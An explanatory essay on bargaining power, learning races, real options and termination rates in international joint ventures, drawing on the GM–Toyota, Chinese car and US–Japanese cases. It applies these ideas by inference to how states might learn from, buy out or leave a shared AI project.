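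Newcomers can also upset an old bargain. The three big American carmakers had become insiders in Canada by the time Asian companies arrived, and the two groups then competed for favourable treatment from the government. A two-party model does not account for this competition. It is also possible for one side to gain without the other losing. In Kenya, the power company IberAfrica had a seven-year contract that many considered expensive. It voluntarily cut its charges in 2002 and later won a new 15-year contract with a capacity fee 50% below the original, giving up some yearly income in return for many more years of business.

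The political bargaining model describes these cases better than Vernon's does, but it is much harder to prove wrong. Vernon predicted which way bargaining power would shift, so a study that follows companies over time can contradict him. Eden and colleagues expect the side with more actual bargaining power to do better, after allowing for its resources, its goals and every political, economic and institutional constraint. With that many factors, an observer can explain almost any result afterwards. Eden and colleagues support the model with case studies and do not test it statistically. Vernon's narrower thesis is still more useful for forecasting in the industries where it applies.

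### Where the effect is strong

The host's advantage is greatest when the investor has finished a large, immovable project, the host can run it or find someone else who can, and a boom makes it unusually valuable. Companies have more bargaining power when they can move their equipment and still have money to invest. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs abroad, cancelled new investment and sought help from the US government. According to Eden and colleagues, the companies defeated the programme. Kobrin notes that oil companies elsewhere regained some power as drilling moved into deep and difficult waters, where governments needed their technology again.

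The threat of losing future investors is less reliable. Shim and colleagues studied new projects that investors from 56 countries started in 126 developing countries between 2003 and 2015. A dispute reduced later investment in the same industry when that industry needed few fixed assets, but had no significant effect in oil and gas, telecommunications and utilities. One explanation is that a company's misfortune creates an opening for its competitors. In 2018, Burkina Faso ended its agreement with one company over a huge manganese deposit. Many other companies were interested, even though the government had already had an earlier dispute over the same mine. The host's concern for its reputation may therefore give the least protection to investors with large fixed assets, who have the most to lose.

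Arbitration would probably help less in a shared AI project than it does in mining, though this is an inference. Investment treaties mainly protect investors against a host government, so they might not cover one member state's claim against another. Damages could repay the cost of a data centre, but there may be no realistic sum that would let a member catch up after being shut out of a leading AI system.

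## What happens when joint-venture partners learn from each other?

In Vernon's model, the host government gains power partly by learning to do without the foreign company. An international joint venture is a separate business that firms from different countries own together. Both partners can learn, and either might be the first to stop needing the other.

Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, base their theory of instability on this kind of learning. A foreign firm entering a country usually has technology and money but doesn't know how to deal with local officials, workers and distributors, so it takes a local partner who does. As the foreign firm learns to do this itself, it depends less on the partner and gains bargaining power, until the original bargain is obsolete. Inkpen and Beamish define instability as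 a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them finds unplanned and premature, so a closure that both planned does not count.

This is nearly the reverse of Vernon's story, because here the foreign partner learns and the local partner loses bargaining power. Both partners can learn in the same venture, and the balance of power then depends on which one learns faster.

Farrell and Kharabsheh, in *Antecedents and Performance Consequences of Learning Success In International Joint Ventures*, point out that a foreign firm can learn a country's tastes and customs by operating there. But skill in negotiating with the government and access to the local elite belong to particular firms, and a foreign firm may not be able to obtain them through experience or by hiring local managers. A local partner who contributes these should stay useful for longer.

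Farrell and Kharabsheh also surveyed 168 organisations in Malaysian joint ventures. Foreign partners achieved more of their learning goals when they valued learning, had more control over the venture and had run it for longer. They also learned more when the two partners depended on each other, which is a problem for stability because learning reduces that dependence. Partners with more earlier international experience learned less, perhaps because they assumed they already knew what to do. The survey measured learning and business performance, not whether ventures later broke up, so it supports only the first half of Inkpen and Beamish's argument.

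### Who learns, and who stops contributing

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, studied nine alliances in detail and found that some partners learned better than others. The difference depended on intent (whether a firm enters the alliance to learn), transparency (how easily its partner can observe what it knows) and receptivity (how ready it is to absorb what it sees). According to Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002), in *Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter*, Hamel thought that Japanese firms had more intent and receptivity than their American partners and were less transparent. The result could be a learning race, in which each partner tries to absorb the other's skills first. Nine cases can illustrate how such a race works, but they are too few to establish how common it is.

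A firm that has learned what it wanted from a joint venture can leave or stay. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, explain this choice by separating two kinds of benefit. Common benefits, as Khanna (1998) defines them, go to all the partners, like the profit on a car they build jointly. Private benefits go to only some of them, for instance when one firm uses what it has learned in its other factories. Competition inside the alliance is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large relative to its common ones. Their relative size depends on what the firm does outside the alliance, since a firm with many other businesses has more places to use a new skill.

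Suppose a foreign partner needs two years to learn the local market, while the local partner needs four to learn the technology. The venture costs each $10 million a year and gives each a common benefit of $6 million a year as long as both contribute. A partner that finishes learning gains another $30 million in its own business, whether or not the venture continues. The table shows each side's total over four years, in millions of dollars.

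| Yearly common benefit to each | After year two | Foreign partner's total | Local partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Foreign partner leaves | 22 | −8 |
| 6 | Both stay to year four | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | Both stay to year four | 38 | 38 |

With a common benefit of 6, both partners lose 4 a year while they learn. The foreign partner gets its private benefit after two years and leaves, because it would only lose money by staying. The local partner has then paid for half of the learning it needed and cannot use it. With a common benefit of 12, the venture is worth keeping even apart from the learning, so the foreign partner stays and the local partner finishes learning. They may well carry on after year four.

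The local partner could offer to pay the foreign partner to stay. Two more years would cost the foreign partner 8 and bring the local partner 22, and if they split the surplus of 14 evenly, the local partner pays 15. It would then have lost 1 in total over the four years, although the venture as a whole would have made 28, so it would not have joined if it had foreseen this. This is hold-up again, except that the sunk investment is in teaching a partner instead of digging a mine.

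### Why would the slower learner join?

That last point is a serious difficulty for the theory. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, cite Inkpen's later view that the idea of a race to learn is "largely unrealistic", because it is unclear why a likely loser would enter. *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) also raises the objection that the simple economics of Khanna and colleagues' model is somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances.

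Arora and colleagues answer with a model in which firms decide whether to teach each other before they bargain over the proceeds. Let V be the value of the joint project and I the total cost of sharing knowledge, split equally. Before any teaching, neither firm has a useful alternative. Afterwards each has an outside option, worth f to the faster learner and s to the slower one. With the Nash division, both firms are willing to share only if

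V − I ≥ f − s.

Both firms will join only if the project's net value is at least as large as the gap that learning opens between their outside options. Suppose a project is worth 100 and teaching costs each firm 10. If the faster learner could afterwards make 85 alone and the slower one nothing, the slower one would receive half of the remaining 15, or 7.5. That is less than it would spend on teaching, so it refuses, and both lose a project that would have been worth 80 after costs. If the faster learner limits its own learning so that it could make only 70 alone, the slower one receives 15 and comes out 5 ahead, while the faster learner makes 75 after costs rather than nothing.

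A strong partner may do best by learning less than it could. Arora and colleagues cite Toyota, which keeps the consultants who help its suppliers apart from the department that buys from them, so that suppliers can accept help without fearing a demand for lower prices. They also cite a Cisco executive who recommended internal barriers to keep a partner's confidential information from teams developing similar technology. Paying the weaker partner to teach does not solve the problem in this model, because it could take the money and hold back what it knows, and no court can check how well it taught.

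In practice, some partners hold back knowledge. When the American moulding company Nypro worked with Vistakon, part of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses, Nypro's managers resisted merging the two engineering teams. They feared that Vistakon would use Nypro's trade secrets to find another way of making lenses or to bargain harder over the next supply contract. At SEMATECH, a research consortium of semiconductor manufacturers, members were reluctant to share the manufacturing methods on which they competed. The consortium dropped its plan to develop a complete state-of-the-art production process and turned to spreading existing knowledge. Neither partnership broke up over this, but both produced less shared knowledge than they could have. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* explains that a partner who shares openly invites others to exploit it, but if everyone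 tries to learn as much as possible while sharing little, there is less to learn.

### General Motors and Toyota

A learning race seemed likely at New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), a car plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors and Toyota opened in 1984 as equal partners. The companies were rivals, and each had something to learn. GM wanted Toyota's production methods, which made better cars at lower cost. The venture would also show whether Japanese companies could succeed in America with American workers (Breslow, 2010, *NUMMI Car Plant Closes in California*). Toyota trained the plant's supervisors in Japan and let GM see how its system worked.

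GM was slow to benefit from this. It first tried to copy single tools into its other plants, such as the cord that a worker pulls when something goes wrong. *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) recounts that these tools did not work without the teams that NUMMI had built around them. The first advisers to return from NUMMI were isolated and had no shared language for explaining what they had seen. GM later organised the transfer more systematically. *Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) credits knowledge from NUMMI as a key factor in GM's improvement in quality and productivity, but This American Life's *NUMMI 2015* (2015) notes that GM's cars still did not match Japanese imports in quality. Both accounts can be right if GM improved a good deal but started a long way behind.

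The plant ran for 25 years and made nearly 8 million vehicles. GM withdrew in 2009 during its bankruptcy reorganisation. In a statement reprinted in Lean Blog's *GM Dumps NUMMI Partnership with Toyota* (2009), GM said it withdrew because the two companies could not agree on a future product plan that made sense for everyone. Toyota's *Launch of New Management Systems* says the company decided it would be difficult to go on alone. The last car left the line on 1 April 2010.

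NUMMI doesn't look much like a learning race. Toyota opened its factory methods to a competitor, and neither firm left as soon as it had learned what it wanted. In Khanna and colleagues' terms, the partners ran out of common benefits when there was no longer a car that both wanted to build there. But NUMMI is a single plant, and Toyota may have had little to fear from a partner that found its methods so hard to copy.

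### Chinese car ventures

China tried to bring about learning in joint ventures through policy. From 1994 it limited foreign ownership of car ventures to 50%, so foreign carmakers needed a Chinese partner to produce there. That partner was always a state-owned firm. The government also required local parts and research centres. It lifted the ownership limit in 2022.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, measured how much the Chinese partners learned. They compared the relative strengths of each venture's cars with those of the cars its Chinese partner designed itself. Comparing the partners with Chinese carmakers that had no foreign partner could mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. BMW's venture with Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with FAW makes fuel-efficient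 ones. If knowledge passes to the partner, Brilliance's own cars should have relatively strong engines, and FAW's should be relatively fuel-efficient.

The data came from J.D. Power's surveys of Chinese car owners between 2001 and 2014, which covered nineteen measures of quality, from engine faults to seats. Bai and colleagues paired every model made by a joint venture with every model of a Chinese carmaker sold in the same year. In 723 of the 13,946 pairs, the Chinese firm was a partner in the venture. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some measure, its Chinese partner's own models in the same market segment scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on that measure than other Chinese firms' models.

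Owners of the Chinese partners' models reported 498 problems per 100 cars in 2001, while the ventures' models averaged 179 over the whole period. Closing 9.8% of that gap would remove about 31 problems per 100 cars. Reported problems with the partners' models fell by 375 per 100 cars, so learning through shared ownership explains 8.3% of the improvement. Bai and colleagues kept this figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

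Several checks support the idea that the similarity comes from learning. It appeared only in ventures formed before 2000, when Chinese firms had almost no experience making passenger cars and could hardly have picked a partner for its particular strengths. It was clearest in partnerships more than ten years old. It persisted when the partners' factories were in different provinces, and it was no greater where more customers knew about the partnership. Patents played almost no part, since only 27 of the industry's 10,626 recorded transfers and licences came from a joint venture.

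Workers who changed jobs seem to have carried much of the knowledge. Using career histories from LinkedIn, Bai and colleagues attribute 34% of the effect to workers who moved from a venture to the Chinese partner, and another 14% to suppliers the two shared. They warn that these percentages do not establish cause. Of the workers who left a venture for a Chinese carmaker, about 27% went to the venture's own partner, roughly three times the share expected by chance, and the rest took their experience to other Chinese carmakers.

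The 8.3% therefore leaves out whatever China learned from foreign carmakers that reached the whole industry, including firms with no partner. Those firms' problems fell from 348 per 100 cars in 2001–03 to 133 in 2014. The figure still suggests that sharing ownership gives a partner only a modest head start in learning over firms outside the venture, and that even this takes years.

Learning on this scale did not destroy the ventures. Volkswagen's partnership in Shanghai, which dates from 1984, was still making cars thirty years later. That is only weak evidence against Inkpen and Beamish, because a foreign carmaker that left its partner could not set up alone in China while the ownership limit lasted.

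### Did Japanese firms learn and then take over?

Japanese manufacturers in the United States faced no such limit. Some American writers had accused them of using joint ventures as Trojan horses, to learn their partners' skills and then buy them out or close the venture and continue alone. *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?* (Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow, 1999) tracked American–Japanese joint ventures over time and concluded that the Japanese partners had not behaved this way.

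Hennart, Roehl and Hagen summarise an earlier version of the study, which began with the 58 such ventures that were manufacturing in the US in 1980. By 1989 the Japanese partner had bought 13 of them outright, the American partner had bought seven, 21 still had the same owners in the same proportions, and four had been liquidated. The Trojan horse idea fits the 13 Japanese buyouts but not the 28 ventures that the American partner bought or whose ownership stayed the same. If the Japanese partners also arranged all four liquidations, the idea would fit 17 cases.

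The summary omits what happened to the other 13 ventures. Even if Japanese partners had bought all of them, that would make 26 takeovers, fewer than the 28 cases that contradict the theory. Japanese partners did buy out American partners almost twice as often as the reverse. But a buyout can have many causes, such as an owner wanting cash, and the count doesn't show what either partner had learned.

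One partner could also have exploited the other without any change in ownership. Hennart and colleagues concede that a Japanese firm could have kept its stake while using what it learned in other businesses. They looked for this in a second test, on 65 Japanese manufacturers that had entered the US by 1985. If partners were a good source of skills, firms that started with an American partner should have grown faster than firms that started alone. By 1989, the firms that started with a partner had no significant advantage in employees, products or subsidiaries. The sample is small enough that the test could have missed a modest effect, and the drawbacks of working with a partner might have cancelled out the help.

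The theory's defenders could reasonably offer another explanation. Hennart and colleagues note that American firms had found effective ways to protect their core technology. If the firms did so because they feared a race, that fear kept them from sharing knowledge, even though few takeovers followed.

On this evidence, the learning race is a special case. Learning shifts bargaining power, but it breaks up a venture only if the partners have too little left to gain from working together. Many partners also protect themselves or choose not to race. Inkpen and Beamish's argument is most convincing when one partner contributes only what the other can learn quickly, and much weaker when that partner keeps bringing something new.

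### How a member of an AI project would learn

Applying this to a shared AI project is again an inference. A member could learn through seconded staff, the project's code, its training methods, the model weights, or the model's answers.

Seconded staff are most like the workers who moved between Chinese carmakers. An engineer who has helped to train a large model knows which experiments failed and how to tell when a training run is going wrong, and takes that knowledge home. A member that received only the code might, like GM with its cords, have a tool but lack people who know how to use it. Written training methods would help, but a government that wanted to learn would probably do best to send many engineers and employ them together when they returned, since GM's isolated advisers achieved so little.

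A member with a full copy of the weights can run the model immediately if it has enough computers, even without knowing how the model was made, whereas a partner that understood how Toyota built cars still had to build a factory. But the copy doesn't give the member the ability to make the next model, so it improves the member's outside option immediately and then loses value as better models appear.

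The last channel is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It requires no access to staff, code or weights. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, of learning from its models in this way. If a competitor can do this, a member of a joint project with generous access to the shared model surely could too.

Developers commonly use distillation, including to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing ones. The accusation alone does not show how much DeepSeek gained.

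Researchers could look for such an effect with a method like the one Bai and colleagues used for cars. A Chinese model that had learned mainly from one American model should share that model's particular strengths and weaknesses more than those of other American models. Even a clear match could have another explanation, because developers also train on much of the same public text.

In a shared project, distillation weakens one of the protections that MacAskill proposes. Dividing the weights among several sites stops a member from taking a complete copy, but not from collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. The project could limit how many answers each member collects and watch for suspicious patterns of use. A member that distils the model still depends on others to build a stronger one, so it has reason to stay as long as the project keeps improving its model.

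The largest member may have the most to gain from learning. The private benefits that Khanna and colleagues describe depend on what a firm can do outside the alliance. The US has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could use a new training method immediately, while a smaller member that learned the same method might lack the chips to try it. Smaller members therefore have reason to hold back their best ideas, as Nypro did. MacAskill's ban on large training runs outside the project would reassure them if the US obeyed it, because it would limit what the US could do with their ideas after leaving.

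Arora and colleagues extend their model to a leading firm with two partners and find that overlap between the partners can encourage or discourage sharing. If the leader can learn from one partner, drop it and finish the work with the other, each partner has more reason to keep its knowledge to itself. But if both partners would teach the leader much the same thing, a leader that dropped both would gain little from what it learned from the second, so its outside option would be lower and each partner could share more safely. Two small countries with similar research strengths might therefore be safer in the project together than either would be as the sole partner of the US, provided that neither could take over the other's work.

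## When does a partner buy out the other or leave?

A partner that has learned enough to manage alone may buy the other's share of a joint venture or leave. It may also do so because of news about the market, even if neither partner has learned anything from the other. Bruce Kogut developed this idea in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), which treats a joint venture as a real option.

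A real option is a right, but not a duty, to do something later at a certain cost, such as enlarging a factory or buying a partner's shares. A firm that doesn't know whether a new market will grow can pay for part of a venture now and wait. It buys the rest if demand grows, and otherwise has risked only its first stake. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, warn against calling every future possibility an option. The holder needs better access to the opportunity than other firms have, for instance through a contract or knowledge gained in the venture.

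### What is a right to buy worth?

Suppose firms A and B each own half of a venture worth 100. Next year it will be worth either 160 or 40, with even odds, and A will have the right to buy B's half for 50. In the good case, B's half is worth 80, so A gains 30 by buying it. In the bad case, B's half is worth 20, so A doesn't buy. The right is therefore worth 15 on average, before discounting for the year's wait. If the two possible values were 190 and 10, it would be worth 22.5, because A would gain 45 in the good case and could still decline to buy in the bad one.

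A smaller first stake makes the right more valuable. Tong, Reuer and Peng (2008), in *International Joint Ventures and the Value of Growth Options*, write the gain from buying as

(1 − α)V − P,

where α is the share the firm already owns, V is what it thinks the whole venture is worth and P is the price of the remaining shares. If A owned only a quarter and could buy the other three-quarters for 75, it would gain 45 in the good case. It would also have less money at risk in the bad one.

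All of A's gain comes from B. Without the contract, B's half would be worth 80 or 20, an average of 50. With it, B ends up with 50 or 20, an average of 35. Chi and McGuire (1996), in *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning*, show that one side's gain always equals the other's loss if the two will agree on what the venture is worth. B should therefore ask for 15 in advance, which would leave both firms as well off, on average, as they would be without the contract. If they instead wait and negotiate a fair price next year, A will pay 80 for shares worth 80 and gain nothing.

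Both partners can gain from the chance that they will come to value the venture differently, as they might if it turned out to fit much better with one firm's other products. In Chi and McGuire's model, each partner's valuation is high or low independently of the other's. The table applies their model to the same figures. When the valuations differ, the partner with the higher valuation buys the other's half for 50, midway between the 80 that half is worth to the buyer and the 20 it is worth to the seller.

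| Value of whole venture to A | Value of whole venture to B | Chance | Outcome | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 25% | Both keep their shares | 80 | 80 |
| 160 | 40 | 25% | A buys B's half | 110 | 50 |
| 40 | 160 | 25% | B buys A's half | 50 | 110 |
| 40 | 40 | 25% | Both keep their shares | 20 | 20 |

Each partner now averages 65, compared with 50 if they could never trade. Fixing the price at the start or settling it later makes no difference in this model, although Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that late bargaining has its own costs. Two firms might even form a joint venture because they don't yet know which should own the business.

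Some contracts give one partner the right to buy out the other. Tong and Li (2013) found that this was more likely to be the partner whose business better complemented the venture and who had more experience with international joint ventures. That fits Chi and McGuire's argument, since a partner whose business complements the venture is more likely to value it more than the other partner does. Tong and Li also found that firms treated the right to buy and a larger initial stake as substitutes.

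A right to buy can also give a partner paid to teach a reason to share what it knows, because the buyer can refuse to buy if the teaching was poor. Chi and McGuire suggest giving the teacher a large initial share, so that it earns its income from the venture's profits until the other partner buys it out. But once the buyer has learned enough, it can demand a lower price or walk away. Chi and McGuire therefore expect the arrangement to work better for machinery than for know-how, particularly where the law protects know-how poorly.

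### Good news and bad news

Kogut tested the theory on 92 manufacturing joint ventures. He estimated how signals from the product market affected the chance of a buyout at a given time if none had happened yet. Unexpected growth in the market made a buyout more likely. Unexpected shortfalls in product shipments did not affect how likely the partners were to dissolve the venture.

We would expect this asymmetry if the partners hold an option to expand. A partner has reason to use the option after good news and to wait after bad news. Much of the money is already sunk, and a venture whose value has fallen from 100 to 40 may still be worth more running than closed. However, 92 ventures is a small sample for detecting an effect on dissolution, so Kogut's failure to find one is weaker evidence than the effect he did find.

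The result also needs reconciling with Chi and McGuire, because growth that raises the venture's value equally for both partners gives neither a reason to sell. Perhaps growth magnifies an existing difference between the partners' valuations. Suppose the venture is always worth 20% more to A than to B, and arranging a sale costs 10 in fees and disruption. If the venture does badly, B's half is worth 20 to B and 24 to A, and the difference of 4 doesn't cover the cost. If it does well, B's half is worth 80 to B and 96 to A, so a sale leaves 6 for them to share after the cost.

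Li, James and colleagues (2007) report similar evidence from biotechnology in *Real Options*. Folta and Miller found that firms bought more equity in their biotechnology partners when the partner's field had more room to grow and when uncertainty about that field was lower. Real options theory predicts both results. Uncertainty gives a firm reason to keep its option open until the outlook is clearer.

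Bad relations between partners may explain more of the failures than bad markets do. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* found that electronics joint ventures were much less likely to survive if the partners competed with each other outside the venture. The failure rate peaked in the middle of a venture's life.

### Which ventures work as options?

Tong and colleagues asked whether investors value joint ventures as chances to grow. They first estimated each company's "growth option value", the part of its market value that its current earnings can't explain. If a company is worth $10 billion and earns $500 million a year, and investors require a 10% return, those earnings justify a value of $5 billion. The remaining $5 billion is growth option value.

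They found that this share rose with the number of international ventures in which a company held less than 50%, and with the number outside its main business. Other ventures added no growth option value. The result for minority stakes fits the formula above, and new lines of business are where a company has most to discover. The results also cast doubt on claims that investments in emerging economies are especially valuable as options. The measure is rough, because it includes all of investors' hopes for a company, even those unrelated to joint ventures.

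The source of the uncertainty matters too. Uncertainty about demand and exchange rates shrinks with time whatever the firm does, so a firm can hold a small stake and wait. Uncertainty about a partner's honesty or an untried technology may shrink only if the firm acts to reduce it. Data on 6,472 joint ventures between Chinese and foreign firms support this distinction. The size of the foreign investor's stake varied with macroeconomic and institutional uncertainty as option theory predicts. It did not vary this way with cultural distance or with uncertainty about product development, which the investor could reduce by its own efforts. These data concern the stake a firm chooses, so they don't show what later leads to a buyout.

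Waiting can also hurt a firm if a rival may enter first and take the market. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that the firm may then do better to commit early and on a large scale.

### When success ends a venture

If Kogut is right, a joint venture can end because it did well. Trigeorgis and Reuer observe that people once thought of joint ventures as marriages and took a long and harmonious life as the sign of a good one. A buyout after a surge in demand would look like a failure by that standard, although both owners might have made money and one plans to expand.

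Buying out a partner doesn't necessarily benefit the buyer. Kumar (2005), in *The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture*, found that firms that bought a venture in order to grow neither gained nor lost significant value, while firms that sold one to concentrate on their main business gained. One explanation for the buyers' result is that sellers can also see that the market has grown and charge more. Both buyers and sellers gained less in uncertain industries, and Kumar points out that ending a venture means giving up the flexibility it provided. A firm that buys early, for example, can no longer wait for more evidence of growth before committing.

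### Can a state be bought out?

None of this work is about AI projects, so what follows is an inference. For a state in a shared AI project, a right to expand could be a right to buy more computing time, or a larger share of the equity and votes, at a price set in advance. If MacAskill's draft treaty fixed a price at the start for the equity it reserves for later members, a country could stay out, see whether the project worked and buy in only if it did. The founders would bear the risk of failure and give away part of the reward. Selling the shares at their value on the day of purchase would avoid this. A country that waited would also miss what it could learn only by taking part in the research.

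A right to buy another member's share raises a harder problem, because a state joins partly for security. It wants access to the best systems, some say over how other members use them, and assurance that nobody will turn them against it. After selling its share, it would have the money but could still be harmed by how the buyer used the technology.

Suppose B's half of a successful project is worth 80 to B in economic benefits and would be worth 100 to A. Two companies could agree on any price between those figures. But if B is a state and would need another 40 to accept being shut out, it will not sell for less than 120, and A will not pay that much. That extra amount probably grows as the AI becomes more powerful. Good news could therefore make a buyout between states harder, the reverse of what Kogut found among manufacturers. B might still sell its claim on the revenue if it could keep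 its access to the models and its vote on dangerous uses.

If the strongest member of a shared AI project has a copy of the model weights, engineers who understand them and enough computers, it can leave and carry on alone, so it may not need to buy anything. This is an extreme form of the risk Chi and McGuire describe, in which the buyer learns what it needs and leaves without paying. Success may lead one partner in a joint venture between carmakers to buy the other's half of the factory, but in a shared AI project it seems more likely to lead the strongest member to leave.

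### Who has a valuable right to leave?

A right to leave is also a real option, and its value depends heavily on who holds it. Suppose a project will be worth either 80 or 20 to a member next year, with even odds, and the member can leave once it knows which. The last column shows the member's average gain from having this right, compared with being bound to stay.

| Outside option | If membership is worth 80 | If membership is worth 20 | Average value of the right to leave |
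|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays | Stays | 0 |
| 40 | Stays | Leaves | 10 |
| 70 | Stays | Leaves | 25 |
| 90 | Leaves | Leaves | 40 |

Even if a treaty gave every member the same right to withdraw, that right would be worth nothing to the member in the first row of the table and 40 to the member in the last. The US would probably be nearest the bottom because it could resume its own programme. The Netherlands could not easily build a leading model alone, but its right to leave might also be valuable because it would still have an industry whose lithography machines everyone needs. A small country that had helped to pay for data centres abroad would be near the top.

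Li and colleagues note that an option to abandon an investment is worth less when the investor can recover less of what it put in. EFAI's members are in a fairly good position because a government that stopped lending its public computers could use them for something else. The option to leave would be worth less if the founding agreement bound the government to the full five years.

When members pay in instalments, even a weak member has a reason to value the right to leave. Suppose a member with no outside option has paid 20 and owes another 30 when it learns that membership will bring it only 20. By leaving, it avoids a further loss of 10. But the rest of the group loses the 30 it would have paid, while the cost of training stays about the same. In total, the members, including the one that left, lose the 20 that it would have gained from the model.

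The others would do better to cut the member's payment. Any amount below 20 would keep the member in, and an even split of the gain would set the payment at 10. The member might therefore never leave and use its right to do so mainly to get better terms. An exit clause that required a final payment would weaken the threat to leave and protect the remaining members' budget, but it might also discourage cautious countries from joining.

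## How often do international joint ventures end, and is ending a failure?

Published estimates of the share of international joint ventures that break up range from about a third to two-thirds. Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998) cite this range in *The Impact of Joint Venture Status on the Longevity of Japanese Stakes* but object that nobody is sure what the figures mean, even though much advice to managers is based on them. Some studies follow ventures for a few years and others for decades, and their definitions of an ending differ.

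Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury (2001), in *Joint venture instability*, collect three of the earlier results, from Killing, Kogut and the consultancy McKinsey. Barkema and Vermeulen (1997), in *What Differences in the Cultural Backgrounds of Partners Are Detrimental*, used annual reports to follow the foreign ventures of 25 large Dutch companies. Konara, Stone and Mohr give figures for China in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*. The table also includes the 58 American–Japanese ventures from an early version of the "Trojan horse" study by Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow.

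| Study | Sample | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 37 international ventures | Published 1982 | Unsatisfactory performance | 36% |
| Kogut | 92 ventures in the US | First six years | Partners ended the relationship | About 50% |
| McKinsey | Joint ventures among 200+ alliances worldwide | First seven years | Venture ended | 50% (median life) |
| Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow | 58 American–Japanese ventures in the US | 1980–89 | Liquidation or purchase by a partner | 41% |
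| Barkema and Vermeulen | 228 Dutch ventures abroad | 1966–94 | Venture ended, according to annual reports | 49% |
| Konara and colleagues | 459 ventures in China | Founded 1985–2010, followed to 2014 | Foreign partner bought the venture or divested | 24% |

Killing's figure measures poor performance, and a venture can perform badly for years without ending, so it doesn't belong with the others. The other figures count endings, but over very different lengths of time.

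### The effect of time

Researchers who study survival use the hazard rate, the chance that a venture which has lasted this long will end in the coming year. In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, published in Chief Executive, Kogut explains that the rate for the third year is the number of ventures that ended in that year divided by the number still at risk. The number at risk excludes ventures that ended earlier and running ventures that have not yet reached their third year. Statisticians call the lifetimes of surviving ventures "censored" because the study stops before anyone knows how long they will last. Treating these ventures as permanent successes would make joint ventures look safer than they are.

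If the hazard rate is a constant h, the share of ventures that have ended after t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

If each venture has a steady 10% chance of ending each year, about 41% will have ended after five years, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. A researcher could therefore report very different figures for the same ventures depending on when the study stopped. The figure also depends on the mix of ages in the sample. If companies founded ventures at an even pace over ten years, a count at the end of the decade would find that 41% had ended, although 65% of the oldest had.

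Converting the published figures to yearly rates changes how they compare. Half the ventures in Kogut's sample ended within six years, or about 11% a year. McKinsey's median life of seven years implies about 9% a year, if the median allows for ventures that were still running. The Dutch figure of 49% is close to Kogut's, but some of those ventures had been running for nearly three decades. If the companies founded them at an even pace, about 5% of the surviving ventures ended each year. The rate would be higher if they founded most of the ventures late in the period.

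The same calculation for China gives less than 2%, which is probably too low because of how Konara and colleagues built their sample. They included only ventures that were still operating in 2014 and ventures that the foreign partner had bought or divested, so they missed those that ended in other ways. The American–Japanese sample omits ventures that failed before 1980.

Real hazard rates also change over time. In an earlier study by Kogut, which Konara and colleagues summarise, instability peaked in the fifth and sixth years. A study that covers only the first six years therefore includes this peak but little of the calmer period after it. This may explain part of the gap between Kogut's rate and the Dutch one.

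### What counts as an end?

The definition of an ending can matter even more than the period studied. In the American–Japanese sample, the rate by 1989 is 7% if only liquidations count and 41% if purchases by a partner also count. Counting every change in ownership could raise it to as much as 64%. These rates, all from one sample over one period, vary about as widely as the published estimates.

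These events also affect the business differently. Liquidation closes it, but when one partner buys out the other, the joint venture ends and the business usually continues. A sale to an outsider may leave a joint venture in place with a new partner. A shift from equal shares to 60–40 keeps both partners but may give one of them control. Some ventures end because they have finished their work or reached an agreed end date.

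Kogut describes a venture in power generation whose contract gave Asea Brown Boveri the right to buy Westinghouse's share and Westinghouse the right to sell it. He thought the venture was probably a way for Westinghouse to leave a mature industry. A sale under those terms would count toward the instability rate even if both companies had wanted it from the start.

Joint ventures usually seem to end with one partner buying the business. This happened in more than 80% of cases in McKinsey's survey and in 20 of the 24 known endings in the American–Japanese sample. Kogut treats a purchase as a sign that the owners value the business differently, and a dissolution as a sign of business failure or serious conflict.

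Few of these endings are planned, however. Makino, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures*, call an ending intended if the venture has achieved its original purpose, and unintended if something unforeseen prevents it from continuing. About 90% of the endings in their sample were unintended. If 80% of those endings were also sales between partners, as McKinsey found in its sample, at least 70% would be both unintended and sales between partners. The samples differ, so this is only suggestive, but an unplanned ending can evidently leave a working business behind.

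Benjamin Gomes-Casseres's 1987 article, *Joint Venture Instability: Is It a Problem?*, treats changes in ownership as a way for firms to adapt to new conditions. In *Working Abroad, Working with Others* (1997), Barkema, Shenkar and colleagues cited that article among their evidence for the "high failure rate" of international joint ventures.

Yan and Zeng (1999) criticise this habit in *International Joint Venture Instability*, arguing that earlier research had no consistent definition of instability, left its connection with performance unclear, and studied how ventures ended instead of how they developed. They propose a neutral definition that covers the whole process of change. This would stop researchers from counting every reorganisation as a failure, but it would also make instability harder to measure, because a slow change in control has no clear date, unlike a sale. Piaskowska, Nadolska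 and Barkema (2017) still open *Embracing Complexity* with an estimate that 40–60% of joint ventures "are considered to be failures", though they measure performance by stock-market returns as well as survival.

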